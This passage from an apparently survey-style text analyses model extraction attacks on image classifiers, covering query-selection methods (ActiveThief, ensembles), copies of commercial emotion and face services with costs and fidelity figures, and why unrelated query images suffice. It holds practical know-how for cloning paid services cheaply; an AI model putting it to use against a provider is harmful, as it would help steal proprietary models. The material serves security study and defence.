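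The policy made sensible choices for some of these pools. When querying the bird classifier with ILSVRC images, it favoured goldfinches, house finches, juncos and indigo buntings, followed by other animals such as vine snakes and jaguars. For indoor scenes, it favoured libraries, pool tables, bookcases and other things found in rooms. But a random sample of ILSVRC already includes many birds and much furniture, which may be why favouring them added so little.

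Orekondy and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as consistent across all victims, but the copy of Diabetic5 lost accuracy with two of the three pools. They explain that this victim was confident about every image. If the certainty reward is always close to 1, it stays close to its own recent average, and the scores barely move. The categories that the policy came to prefer in ILSVRC included manhole covers, pizzas, shields and woks, which are round like a photograph of a retina. The resulting copy was still 3.1 points worse than one trained on a random draw, though chance alone could produce a difference of that size on this test set.

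The same problem would arise with any service that returns only labels, since the certainty reward would then be 1 for every image. That would be a serious drawback, because certainty was the most useful reward with D². Adding the diversity and loss rewards made the copies slightly worse with D², since these rewards push the policy away from the victim's own images. With ILSVRC, using all three rewards together improved the copies marginally at most. The researchers also chose the rewards for each kind of pool based on which did best in the experiments, which an attacker without the victim's test images could not do.

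*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* still uses the policy, with a loss-based reward. However, the attacker's pool there is 20% of the dataset that the victim's training images also came from, so it contains no irrelevant images for the policy to avoid.

### Letting the copy choose its own queries

Pal and colleagues adapted active learning more directly. Their attacker uses the copy itself to judge which images would be most informative, and needs no category labels for the pool. They assumed that the victim returns only labels. The attack runs in rounds:

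1. The attacker sends a random batch of images to the victim and stores the labels.
2. The attacker trains a copy on all the labels collected so far.
3. The copy classifies every image in the pool that the attacker has not yet sent.
4. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick the next batch, which the attacker sends to the victim before returning to step 2.

Only the batches sent to the victim use up the budget. Running the copy on the rest of the pool takes computing time but no queries. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attacker sets aside 4,000 randomly chosen images to check the copy during training, uses 2,000 for the first batch and sends the remaining 14,000 in ten batches of 1,400.

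Pal and colleagues compared random selection with four rules:

- The uncertainty rule picks the images for which the copy's probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. Entropy is zero when the copy gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely.
- The k-centre rule picks images whose predictions differ most from those for the images already sent. It measures the distance from each candidate's probabilities to those of the nearest image in the transfer set, takes the candidate with the largest distance, adds it to the set and repeats.
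- The adversarial rule picks images that lie close to the copy's decision boundary. For each candidate, an algorithm called DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the copy change its answer, and the rule takes the images that need the least change.
- The combined rule uses the adversarial rule to make a shortlist as long as the whole budget, then applies the k-centre rule to the shortlist.

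The rules can disagree about the same candidates. Suppose the attacker of the bird service has already sent three images, and the copy's current probabilities for them (sparrow, gull, heron) are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Three candidates are left:

| Candidate | Copy's probabilities | Entropy | Squared distance to nearest image already sent |
|---|---|---|---|
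| Teapot | (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) | 1.10 | 0.003 |
| Kitchen | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.86 | 0.095 |
| Lamp post | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0.39 | 0.545 |

The uncertainty rule selects the teapot, because the copy gives the three classes nearly equal probabilities. The k-centre rule selects the lamp post, which the copy confidently classifies as a heron. No image already sent has a similar prediction, whereas the teapot's prediction is almost the same as the third image's. The victim's answer for the lamp post will therefore show whether the copy is right about what counts as a heron.

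The adversarial rule and the uncertainty rule can also select different pictures, because the adversarial rule measures distance in pixels. Suppose a copy chooses between two classes by whether a score is above or below zero. One picture has a score of 1 that changes by 2 per unit of change in the pixels, so it is about 0.5 units from the boundary. Another has a score of 2 that changes by 10 per unit, so it is 0.2 units from the boundary. The uncertainty rule selects the first picture and the adversarial rule selects the second.

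Pal and colleagues explain that neither rule is enough by itself. The adversarial rule may pick many near-identical pictures from the same part of the decision boundary, while the k-centre rule may pick pictures that are unusual but not informative. The combined rule is meant to avoid both faults.

### Fidelity at each budget

The four victims recognised handwritten digits, types of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 objects and 43 kinds of traffic sign. The pool was 100,000 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The victim and the copy had the same architecture, with 12 convolutional layers, and the copy started from random weights in every round. The table gives fidelity in per cent for random selection and the combined rule, and its last column gives the result of sending the whole pool.

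| Victim | Selection | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | random | 91.6 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| | combined | 95.4 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 | |
| Clothing | random | 62.4 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| | combined | 73.5 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 | |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 63.8 | 68.9 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
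| | combined | 61.5 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 78.4 | |
| Traffic signs | random | 67.7 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| | combined | 70.8 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 86.7 | |

Averaged over the five budgets, the combined rule beat random selection by 12.0 points on clothing, 3.2 on traffic signs, 1.8 on digits and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On clothing, 20,000 chosen images gave almost the same fidelity as the whole pool. On CIFAR-10, the task most similar to ordinary photographs, the combined rule did worse than random selection at two of the five budgets.

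The smaller differences are unreliable, because fidelity did not always rise with the budget. On clothing, the combined rule's fidelity was 2.4 points lower with 25,000 queries than with 20,000. Each test set has at least 10,000 images, so sampling error cannot explain a drop of that size. Chance variation between training runs probably caused it. A gain of 2 or 3 points at a single budget is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, although the gains on traffic signs appear at all five budgets.

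Uncertainty was the least dependable of the individual rules, doing worse than random selection in 6 of the 20 comparisons. The adversarial and combined rules each did worse than random in 2, and k-centre did in 1. The combined rule gave the best result in 13.

Pal and colleagues report that their attack, with 30,000 queries, had on average 4.70 times the fidelity of an attack that used 100,000 queries of random noise. But noise is a very weak baseline. The copy trained on noise had a fidelity of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve, and 17.6% on clothing. The victims gave most of the noise images the same few labels, mainly "frog" for the CIFAR-10 classifier and "6" for the digit classifier, so the copy was trained on hardly any examples of the other classes.

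Nearly all of the 4.70-fold gain comes from replacing noise with photographs. Choosing photographs at random from the same pool, with the same 30,000 queries, gave about 4.5 times the fidelity of the noise attack. The combined rule improved fidelity over random selection by a factor of about 1.06 on average, with most of that gain coming from the clothing task.

Other conditions mattered as much as the selection rule. Pal and colleagues repeated the attack with 10,000 queries against victims that returned probabilities:

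| Victim | Fidelity from labels (%) | Fidelity from probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Clothing | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| Traffic signs | 72.7 | 86.9 |

Both columns use the best rule for choosing queries on each task. When the traffic-sign classifier returned probabilities, 10,000 queries copied it about as well as 30,000 chosen queries did when it returned labels. On CIFAR-10, the two results were within about a point of each other.

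When the researchers sent the whole pool to the clothing classifier, fidelity fell by 3 to 12 points if the copy's network was smaller or larger than the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues saw little loss from mismatched architectures, but their copies started from ImageNet weights, which may have made matching the architecture less important.

The attacker can also divide the same budget into more rounds, so that queries are chosen using a more recently trained copy. With a budget of 10,000 queries, going from 10 rounds to 20 raised fidelity by 5.3 points on clothing and 0.9 on digits, but by less than 0.1 on the other two tasks. Each extra round requires training the copy again.

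### ActiveThief and a harder comparison

Pal and colleagues republished their method in 2020 as ActiveThief, the name later papers use when they compare against it. One of these papers, *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), tested an attack that trains several copies at once. The four victims were ResNet-34 models that returned only labels. They recognised the objects of CIFAR-10, the 100 classes of the similar CIFAR-100, common objects (Caltech256) and birds (CUBS200). The attacker could make 30,000 queries, chosen from all 1.2 million ILSVRC images. The copies started from ImageNet weights.

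The table gives accuracy in per cent. The rows marked "one copy" use the victim's architecture.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 92.2 | 61.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| One copy, random selection | 75.6 | 43.0 | 59.0 | 33.8 |
| One copy, ActiveThief uncertainty rule | 74.2 | 40.6 | 54.1 | 29.4 |
| One copy, ActiveThief k-centre rule | 74.2 | 42.3 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
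| Ensemble, consensus rule | 81.9 | 48.6 | 62.8 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, voting rule | 82.9 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, consensus and k-centre rules | 81.6 | 49.7 | 68.2 | 45.9 |

Random selection beat the uncertainty rule on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 4.9 points, and beat the k-centre rule on every task except birds. Pal and colleagues had reported better results for selection rules. The difference could be due to the pool, which was twelve times as large, or to the copies starting from pretrained weights. A larger pool contains more unusual images for the uncertainty rule to select, while pretrained features may let a copy learn more from ordinary ones.

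The uncertainty rule's failure fits what Orekondy and colleagues found when they rewarded uncertain answers, though they measured the victim's uncertainty and ActiveThief measures the copy's. In ordinary active learning, every image in the pool belongs to the task, so an image the model is uncertain about probably lies between two classes, but in a pool of unrelated images it may just resemble none of the classes.

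### Several copies at once

Jindal and colleagues suspected that a single copy chooses queries poorly, especially early on, when it has been trained on few labels. Their attacker therefore trains five networks of different designs (AlexNet, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2) on the same labels. The attacker sets aside 3,000 queries for checking the copies and uses the other 27,000 in ten rounds. To choose each new batch, the attacker runs most of the 1.2 million images through all five networks.

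The attacker picks the next images by one of two rules. The consensus rule averages the five networks' probability vectors and takes the images whose average has the highest entropy. The voting rule uses only each network's top class and computes the entropy of the votes. If two networks predict "sparrow", two "gull" and one "heron", the vote shares are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the entropy is about 1.05.

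The consensus and voting rules differ when all the networks are uncertain in the same way. If each of the five networks returns (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the consensus rule gives the picture a high entropy, 1.08, and favors querying it. The voting rule skips it because all five networks vote for "sparrow", which makes the entropy zero.

The ensemble predicts the class that most of its networks choose. With the consensus rule, it was 3.8 to 6.3 points more accurate than a single copy trained on randomly chosen images. But this comparison changes both how the images are chosen and the number and kind of networks. Jindal and colleagues do not include an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images, which would separate the two effects.

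The scores of the individual members suggest that the networks account for most of the gain. Images chosen by five networks were hardly better than randomly chosen images for training a ResNet-34, the architecture used for the single copies. The ResNet-34 member's best accuracy was 74.2% on CIFAR-10, 43.8% on CIFAR-100, 59.4% on common objects and 36.3% on birds, which differs from random selection by −1.4, +0.8, +0.4 and +2.5 points, respectively.

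EfficientNet-B2, the ensemble member most accurate on ImageNet, reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10, more than the full ensemble. An attacker who trained an EfficientNet on randomly chosen images might have done as well, and the published results do not rule this out.

The last row of the table gives better evidence that selecting queries helps. With the same five networks and the same number of queries, adding a k-centre step to the ensemble raised its accuracy by at least 5 points on common objects (256 classes) and about 7 points on birds (200 classes). It made little difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When there are 200 or more classes, a batch chosen only for uncertainty may leave some of them with almost no examples, and choosing varied predictions spreads the queries more widely.

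The same pattern appears in Black-Box Dissector, a 2022 label-only attack that erases parts of its query images. In the comparison by Jindal and colleagues, it beat random selection by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 2.5 points on both common objects and birds. Adding a k-centre step raised its score from 36.3% to 44.4% on birds and from 61.4% to 63.8% on common objects, but lowered it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the attack reached only 14.3%, so far below random selection that the copied model probably failed to train properly.

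### Using the images that the attacker never sends

After 30,000 queries, about 97% of the ILSVRC pool is still unlabelled. Jindal and colleagues let the ensemble label some of these images, which uses no queries. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Raj and colleagues did something similar with their unqueried ultrasound frames.

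To keep only labels that are likely to agree with the victim's, the attacker applies two tests to each image. Flipping it from left to right must change the prediction of at most one of the five networks, and all five must predict the same class with a probability of at least 0.9. The attacker keeps at most 100 images per class, distorts them more strongly, and trains the networks to predict the agreed label anyway. The attacker also keeps the victim's labels in the training set so that the networks do not forget them.

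This extra training did not help reliably. The table shows the change in the ensemble's accuracy, in points:

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | +0.6 | +1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Voting | +0.1 | +2.0 | −2.2 | −2.5 |

Jindal and colleagues blame class imbalance. The ensemble is most confident about the classes that already have the most labelled images, so it adds more images of those classes and neglects the others. For birds, they found that the classes with the most self-labelled images almost always had many victim-labelled images too. The limit of 100 images per class was evidently too loose to prevent this.

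The ensemble's own labels also add no information about the victim beyond what the victim's answers already provide. Training on these labels can make the five networks more consistent, but if all five wrongly predict that the victim labels lamp posts as herons, training on more lamp posts will only reinforce the mistake.

### Accuracy gained and weaknesses shared

Jindal and colleagues also tested whether a copy helps an attacker fool the victim. They altered CIFAR-10 test pictures slightly until a copy misclassified them, then checked how many of the altered pictures the victim also misclassified. Pictures altered using the ResNet-34 member fooled the victim 97.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% and 57.4% for copies made with ActiveThief's uncertainty and k-centre rules. They took the ActiveThief figures from the Black-Box Dissector paper, so differences between the victims or the test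 procedures may explain part of the gap.

The comparison is fairer within the ensemble, where the most accurate copy was among the worst at producing pictures that fool the victim. Pictures made with EfficientNet-B2, which was 13 points more accurate than the ResNet-34 member, fooled the victim only 54.8% of the time. DenseNet-121 came second with 71.6%, and MobileNetV3 came last with 52.4%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet and MobileNet learned the task without reproducing the victim's decision boundaries. For an attacker looking for the victim's weaknesses, the extra accuracy of a stronger network therefore doesn't make up for having a different architecture from the victim's.

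## Copies of commercial image services

The victims described so far were classifiers that researchers ran themselves, knowing the training data, the architecture and the correct answers for the test images. Someone who copies a commercial service knows none of these. Several groups have attacked such services. Their tests show what the queries actually cost, but the missing information makes the copies hard to judge.

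### Microsoft's emotion service

Correia-Silva and colleagues tried to copy the Azure Emotion API, a Microsoft service that located the faces in a picture and returned an emotion for each. They chose a cheaper pricing tier, in which customers mark the position of the face themselves. They marked the whole of each unrelated image as the face, so the service assigned emotions even to photographs with no face. The service could return eight emotions, but it assigned contempt to fewer than 60 of the 3.42 million images, so the researchers dropped that class and gave the copy seven outputs.

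The experiment on the commercial service used the same image sets and test faces as the local experiment on facial expressions. The service itself correctly classified 35.1% of the test faces, averaged over the classes.

| Images sent | Number | Cost | Time | Copy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3,420,662 | $342.07 | 3 days 23 hours | 34.1 |
| Faces (problem-domain) | 65,660 | $6.57 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 35.4 |

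A copy trained on both sets scored 34.8%. Both runs averaged ten images per second and cost ten cents per thousand images. The identical speed suggests the service capped the request rate.

The copy made from unrelated images has a relative accuracy of 0.97, and Correia-Silva and colleagues conclude that random natural images are enough to copy the service's performance. But the service itself was not very accurate. Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%, and the victim model that the researchers trained themselves scored 88.7% on the same faces. A classifier that recognised every happy and neutral face, and called all the others neutral, would score two sevenths, or 28.6%. The researchers do not break the results down by emotion, so the copy may have learned only one or two easy distinctions.

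Two classifiers with similar accuracies may also give very different answers when both accuracies are low. Classifiers that are both right on most images must agree on some of them, but accuracies of 35.1% and 34.1% do not guarantee any agreement. The copy could agree with the service on 99% of the images, or it could be right about none of the same faces and make different mistakes on the rest. Correia-Silva and colleagues must have had the service's answers for the test faces, since they calculated its accuracy, but they did not report how often the copy gave the same ones.

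Unrelated images also compared poorly with faces in this experiment. They cost 52 times as much and gave a copy that was 1.3 points worse, a difference of about 16 test faces.

### A face-attribute service for $30

Orekondy and colleagues attacked a popular image-analysis service, which they do not name, that returned attributes of each face in a picture with a confidence for each attribute. The service looked for faces first and returned nothing for a picture without one, so they had to send photographs of faces. Their well-known claim that $30 buys a reasonable copy of a commercial service therefore rests on problem-domain images, unlike the paper's main results. A classifier needs a separate check to reject irrelevant pictures, and the face search served as that check. The Azure tier that Correia-Silva and colleagues used let the customer bypass the face search.

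The researchers chose query images at random from two collections. CelebA has 220,000 photographs of celebrities, and OpenImages-Faces has 98,000 faces that they cropped from OpenImages photographs, taking no more than five from any one picture. They quote prices of $1 to $2 per thousand queries for such services, so $30 buys between 15,000 and 30,000 queries.

The researchers did not have the service's own test data either, so they sent it about 5,000 images, screened its answers by hand and used the result as test labels. On this test, the copies reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance. This measure is closer to fidelity than to accuracy, because the labels derive from the service's answers. If the screening removed the service's obvious mistakes, the test would overstate how closely the copies follow the service, because copies reproduce far fewer of a victim's mistakes than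 of its correct answers, as the CIFAR-10 attacks showed.

The choice of images mattered more than the choice of network. Copies trained on OpenImages-Faces reached 0.82 on both test sets, while copies trained on CelebA scored lower. Orekondy and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of images in OpenImages-Faces. ResNet-34 and the much larger ResNet-101 did about equally well, although larger networks had made better copies of the researchers' own victim models.

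### Agreement rates in later tests

Later studies report fidelity, which can be measured using only the service's answers, without correct labels. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) queried commercial services with adversarial examples close to the copy's decision boundary. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) summarises the results. The copy of an emotion classifier from Face++, a Chinese provider, had 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy. Copies of services from Microsoft and Clarifai, for tasks such as recognising traffic signs, flowers and indecent images, all exceeded 82% fidelity. However, Yu and colleagues tested the Face++ copy on synthesised images, so its fidelity on ordinary photographs could differ.

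Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report the cheapest result in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*. Before sending any queries, they trained the copy on unlabelled images, for example by having it reconstruct them, so that it learned useful features. They then sent the images the copy was least certain about. With 1,800 queries, costing $2.16, the copy agreed with Clarifai's filter for indecent images on 95.1% of the test images. Such a filter has very few possible answers, so high agreement is easier to reach than on a task with many classes. If 90% of the test images were harmless, a copy that always answered "harmless" would agree with a good filter about 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also copied a flower classifier on Azure, but they had uploaded its training data themselves, so only the platform it ran on was commercial.

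Liang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, attacking the emotion recognition services of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ with four public face datasets. They sent 80% of each dataset as queries and tested the copies on the rest. The table gives fidelity in per cent.

| Face collection | Queries (approx.) | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 3,000 | 77.8 | not tested | 73.6 |
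| FER+ | 3,000 | 63.2 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| RAFDB | 12,000 | 63.5 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| EXPW | 27,000 | 71.1 | 84.3 | 68.4 |

The largest of these runs would cost only about $27 to $40 at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. Agreement between copy and original depended more on which service was copied than on the number of queries. Copies of Microsoft's service agreed with it on at least 80% of the images, while copies of Amazon's and Face++'s mostly stayed below 75%. Liang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that Amazon sorts faces into eight classes and the others into seven.

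Additional queries soon helped less. With RAFDB faces, copies of the Microsoft service reached a fidelity of 68.9% after 256 queries, 77.4% after 1,024, 81.4% after 4,096 and 84.4% after about 12,200. The fidelity after only 256 queries is surprisingly high, probably because the service gave a few common answers, such as "happy" and "neutral", to most of the faces, so even a crude copy would often agree with it.

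Methods that had worked on the researchers' own classifiers helped less against commercial services. On Liang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 classifier, the k-centre rule, which picks varied queries, raised fidelity by 3 to 10 points. On Microsoft's service, it never gained more than a point with RAFDB, and it did worse than random selection at every query budget with EXPW. The adversarial queries from CloudLeak raised fidelity to Amazon's service by an average of 5.6 points with FER+, but generally lowered it for Face++. Starting the copy from pretrained weights helped only marginally. The comparison is imperfect because the local task involved objects and the commercial one involved faces. Still, an attacker would be unwise to count on the savings reported in laboratory experiments.

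### The same services from 2020 to 2022

To see whether commercial services had become harder to copy, Liang and colleagues used HAPI, a public record of about 1.76 million queries to such services between 2020 and 2022 and the answers returned. They trained separate copies on each year's answers and compared the copies. HAPI includes only the top class's score, so they divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. With seven classes, a top score of 0.7 leaves 0.05 for each of the other six.

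Most of the emotion services barely changed. Their answers in successive years usually matched on more than 99% of the images, and the fidelity of the copies stayed about the same. The exception was Microsoft's service, which became 3.0 points more accurate on FER+ faces between 2020 and 2021, while the copy's fidelity rose by 5.9 points. Liang and colleagues think that Microsoft had updated its model and that the new version was easier to copy because it suited these faces better. They found no sign that any provider had strengthened its defences, and tend to believe that most had none aimed at copying.

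This method can only detect defences that alter the answers, because the recorded data would not show whether a provider blocked suspicious accounts or slowed them down.

Microsoft later withdrew emotion prediction to prevent uses that could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. As a result, nobody can repeat the Copycat CNN experiment on the original service.

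### Prices, limits and thefts outside research

The price per query decides which of these attacks are affordable. The table gives published prices in dollars per thousand images.

| Year | Service | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Azure emotion service, cheaper tier | 0.10 |
| 2019 | Baidu | 0.17 |
| 2019 | Azure | 1.00 |
| 2019 | Amazon | 1.30 |
| 2019 | Google | 1.50 |
| 2023 | Microsoft, celebrity recognition | 1.00 |
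| 2023 | Clarifai, image classification | 1.20 |
| 2023 | Google, object detection | 1.25 |
| 2023 | Face++, human body recognition | 1.50 |

The 2019 prices come from *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) and, for Amazon, from *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019). The 2023 prices come from Zhao and colleagues. The typical price changed little between 2019 and 2023, but providers may charge different amounts today.

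The $342 that Correia-Silva and colleagues reported therefore depended on an unusually cheap tier. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, their 3.42 million queries would have cost about $3,400 to $5,100, whereas the 60,000 queries of the main Knockoff Nets experiments would cost $60 to $90. Attackers who need few queries may pay nothing. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* describes attacks meant to fool commercial services, not copy them, and all its experiments stayed within the free quotas.

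Speed is the other limit. At ten images per second, 60,000 queries take 100 minutes, while querying with the Copycat CNN pool takes four days. An attacker who needs only a few thousand queries finishes within minutes and leaves fewer images for the kind of detector described earlier to flag.

Providers can also return less information. According to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), many real services return only the top class. The emotion services that Liang and colleagues attacked returned more. Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ gave an exact score for every class, while Google used five verbal grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely". When the researchers imitated Google's grades by replacing exact scores with the midpoints of a few intervals, fidelity to Amazon's service fell by 1.7 points on average, and fidelity to Face++ hardly changed. This agrees with the Knockoff Nets finding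 that rounding the probabilities gives little protection.

Researchers carried out all the attacks on image services described here, and none of their papers documents a theft by a competitor. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites a $35 million fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a striking real-world example, but that fraud involved an imitated voice, not an image classifier. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such thefts do not happen, because a company that had copied a rival's classifier would have good reason to keep quiet, and the rival would see only a customer who had paid for thousands of queries.

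### Testing a copy on other collections of faces

These attacks give a fairly good idea of the cost of a copy that agrees with a service on a particular set of images. It is harder to find out whether the copy would also agree on the service's customers' images. Liang and colleagues tested part of this by training a copy on one collection of faces and measuring its fidelity on the others. The table shows the results for Amazon's service, in per cent.

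| Copy's query images | Tested on KDEF | Tested on RAFDB | Tested on EXPW | Tested on FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.8 | 33.6 | 37.4 | 33.4 |
| RAFDB | 59.9 | 63.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| EXPW | 67.4 | 57.4 | 71.1 | 65.9 |
| FER+ | 55.2 | 48.3 | 53.1 | 63.2 |

The copy trained on KDEF has the highest fidelity in the table when tested on KDEF and the lowest when tested on any other dataset. KDEF consists of people who exaggerated their expressions on instruction, so its faces are easy to classify and unlike those in ordinary photographs. Correia-Silva and colleagues also took the problem-domain faces for their attack on Azure from KDEF. The copy trained on EXPW, which has the most images and shows people at social events, generalized best, and its fidelity never fell below 57%.

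The KDEF copy has a fidelity of 78% on KDEF faces but 34% on RAFDB. Its value as a replacement for Amazon's service depends on the pictures that Amazon's customers upload. Amazon does not publish those, so it is unclear which figure is closer.

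## Theoretical accounts of why unrelated images suffice

The copy that Liang and colleagues trained on posed faces agreed with Amazon's service much less often on faces from other collections. For an attack with unrelated images to work, however, a copy trained on the victim's answers to pictures of trucks and kitchens must match the victim on pictures of birds. Researchers have several explanations for how this can happen, and the experiments support some better than others.

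### Copycat CNN's hypothesis

Correia-Silva and colleagues took adversarial examples as evidence that a network also responds to images outside its task, and argued that a second network could therefore learn the task from such images. They added that the space a network divides into classes is larger than the part its training images occupy, so the attacker seems to need a large and varied set of queries.

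Whether queries unrelated to the victim's data suffice depends on how the classifier behaves outside that data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that has two inputs, x and y, and separates its two classes by the line y = αx. The victim's data lie between x = 20 and x = 80, and the attacker can query anywhere from 0 to 100. If the same line runs through the whole range, two points are enough to find α, wherever they lie. If the line has a different slope and intercept on each side of the victim's data, the attacker must estimate five numbers, which takes at least six points. Some of these must lie in the middle region, whose position the attacker does not know. With two different pieces on each side, the attacker must estimate nine numbers, which takes at least ten points. The classifier behaves the same on the victim's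 data in all three cases.

Unrelated queries help only if the victim classifier applies some of the same rules to images inside and outside its task. Correia-Silva and colleagues do not specify what these rules are. Their hypothesis also implies that random noise should work, because the victim classifies noise just as it classifies photographs. But when Pal and colleagues used noise to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy did about as well as guessing.

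### When victim and copy share their features

The simplest possibility is that the two regions share a set of features. The following case illustrates this under idealised assumptions, which no attack described so far meets exactly.

An image network first turns a picture x into d numbers, its features φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x). The final layer then computes a raw score for each class c:

z_c = b_c + w_c1 φ₁(x) + … + w_cd φ_d(x)

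Suppose that the copy already has exactly the victim's features and lacks only the numbers b and w. Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores. With class K as a reference,

ln(p_c / p_K) = (b_c − b_K) + (w_c1 − w_K1) φ₁(x) + … + (w_cd − w_Kd) φ_d(x)

The attacker gets the left side from the victim's answer and computes the features by running the picture through the copy. The unknowns are then d + 1 differences for each class. Each picture gives one equation per class, so d + 1 pictures determine all the differences, provided that no picture's list (1, φ₁, …, φ_d) is a weighted sum of the others' lists. For ResNet-34, d is 512, so 513 queries would be enough. The solution determines the layer except for an amount added equally to every class score, which doesn't change the probabilities.

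The derivation does not depend on what the pictures show. The earlier example, in which pictures of a lemon and a zebra revealed how a classifier scores warblers, was the case d = 2. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses the same equations to recover a linear regression with d inputs from d + 1 queries.

An example with one feature f shows how much the attack depends on the detail of the victim's answers. Let the victim's log-odds for warbler over sparrow be 2f − 1, so that the boundary is at f = 0.5. Two pictures with f = 3 and f = 4 have log-odds of 5 and 7, or probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.9991. The slope is 7 − 5 = 2 and the intercept is 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, so the attacker recovers the line exactly, even though both pictures are far on the warbler side of the boundary. If the victim rounds to two decimals,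 it returns 0.99 and 1.00, which correspond to log-odds of about 4.6 and infinity, and the calculation fails. If the victim returns only labels, it answers "warbler" twice, and the attacker learns nothing about where the boundary lies below f = 3.

Rounding loses much less information when the pictures are near the boundary. At f = 0 and f = 1, the rounded answers are 0.27 and 0.73, which give a slope of 1.99 and an intercept of −0.99.

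This case helps explain why pretrained weights, diverse images and detailed output all improved the copies in the experiments. Pretrained weights give the copy features close to the victim's. Diverse images are necessary because if a feature has the same value in every image, the attacker cannot separate its weight from the constant. Diverse images also make it more likely that some answers fall between the extremes, which is probably why rounding to two decimals did little harm in Knockoff Nets. Detailed output supplies the equations, which a label does not.

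The equations also use the probabilities of classes that never rank first. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), researchers queried a clothing classifier only with handwritten digits, and their copy reached 66.7% accuracy. They attribute this to small changes in the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes.

### Where real networks break the assumptions

Fine-tuning changes the victim's features as well as its last layer, so the attacker has to learn both. Orekondy and colleagues sent 60,000 queries to their bird classifier and got back about 12 million independent numbers (60,000 × 199), which give too few equations to determine ResNet-34's 21 million weights. The rest of the information must have come from the copy's pretrained weights and from the tendency of training to settle on similar solutions.

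Some features may also barely respond to unrelated images. If a feature detects a certain wing pattern and is almost zero on every photograph of furniture, a small error in the victim model's outputs becomes a large error in the estimate of that feature's weight. The attacker also trains the copy in small steps instead of solving equations for the weights, and training may stop well short of the solution.

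Shared starting features are not strictly necessary, however. Pal and colleagues' copies started from random weights and reached 82% fidelity to a CIFAR-10 classifier after training only on the labels it gave to 100,000 unrelated photographs. A copy can evidently also learn suitable features from the classifier's answers.

### Distillation with the wrong images

Distillation offers a better test of this, because the researchers own the teacher and can vary the images freely. A student trained only on the teacher's probabilities learns to map images to probabilities. Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, trained ResNet-18 students from random weights on the outputs of ResNet-50 teachers, using at most 50,000 images. The images included ImageNet photographs from classes outside the teacher's task, food photographs, abstract patterns drawn by short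 graphics programs, randomly placed coloured shapes, and noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher's task | Teacher | Student: teacher's own images | ImageNet, other classes | Food | Abstract patterns | Coloured shapes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 69.2 |
| Satellite images | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 54.6 |
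| Pet breeds | 91.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 42.2 | 3.4 |
| Aircraft types | 91.3 | 89.6 | 83.9 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 40.7 | 1.1 |

The student did not need photographs for the two easier tasks. Distinguishing between breeds or aircraft required more varied images, and ImageNet was the best unrelated source.

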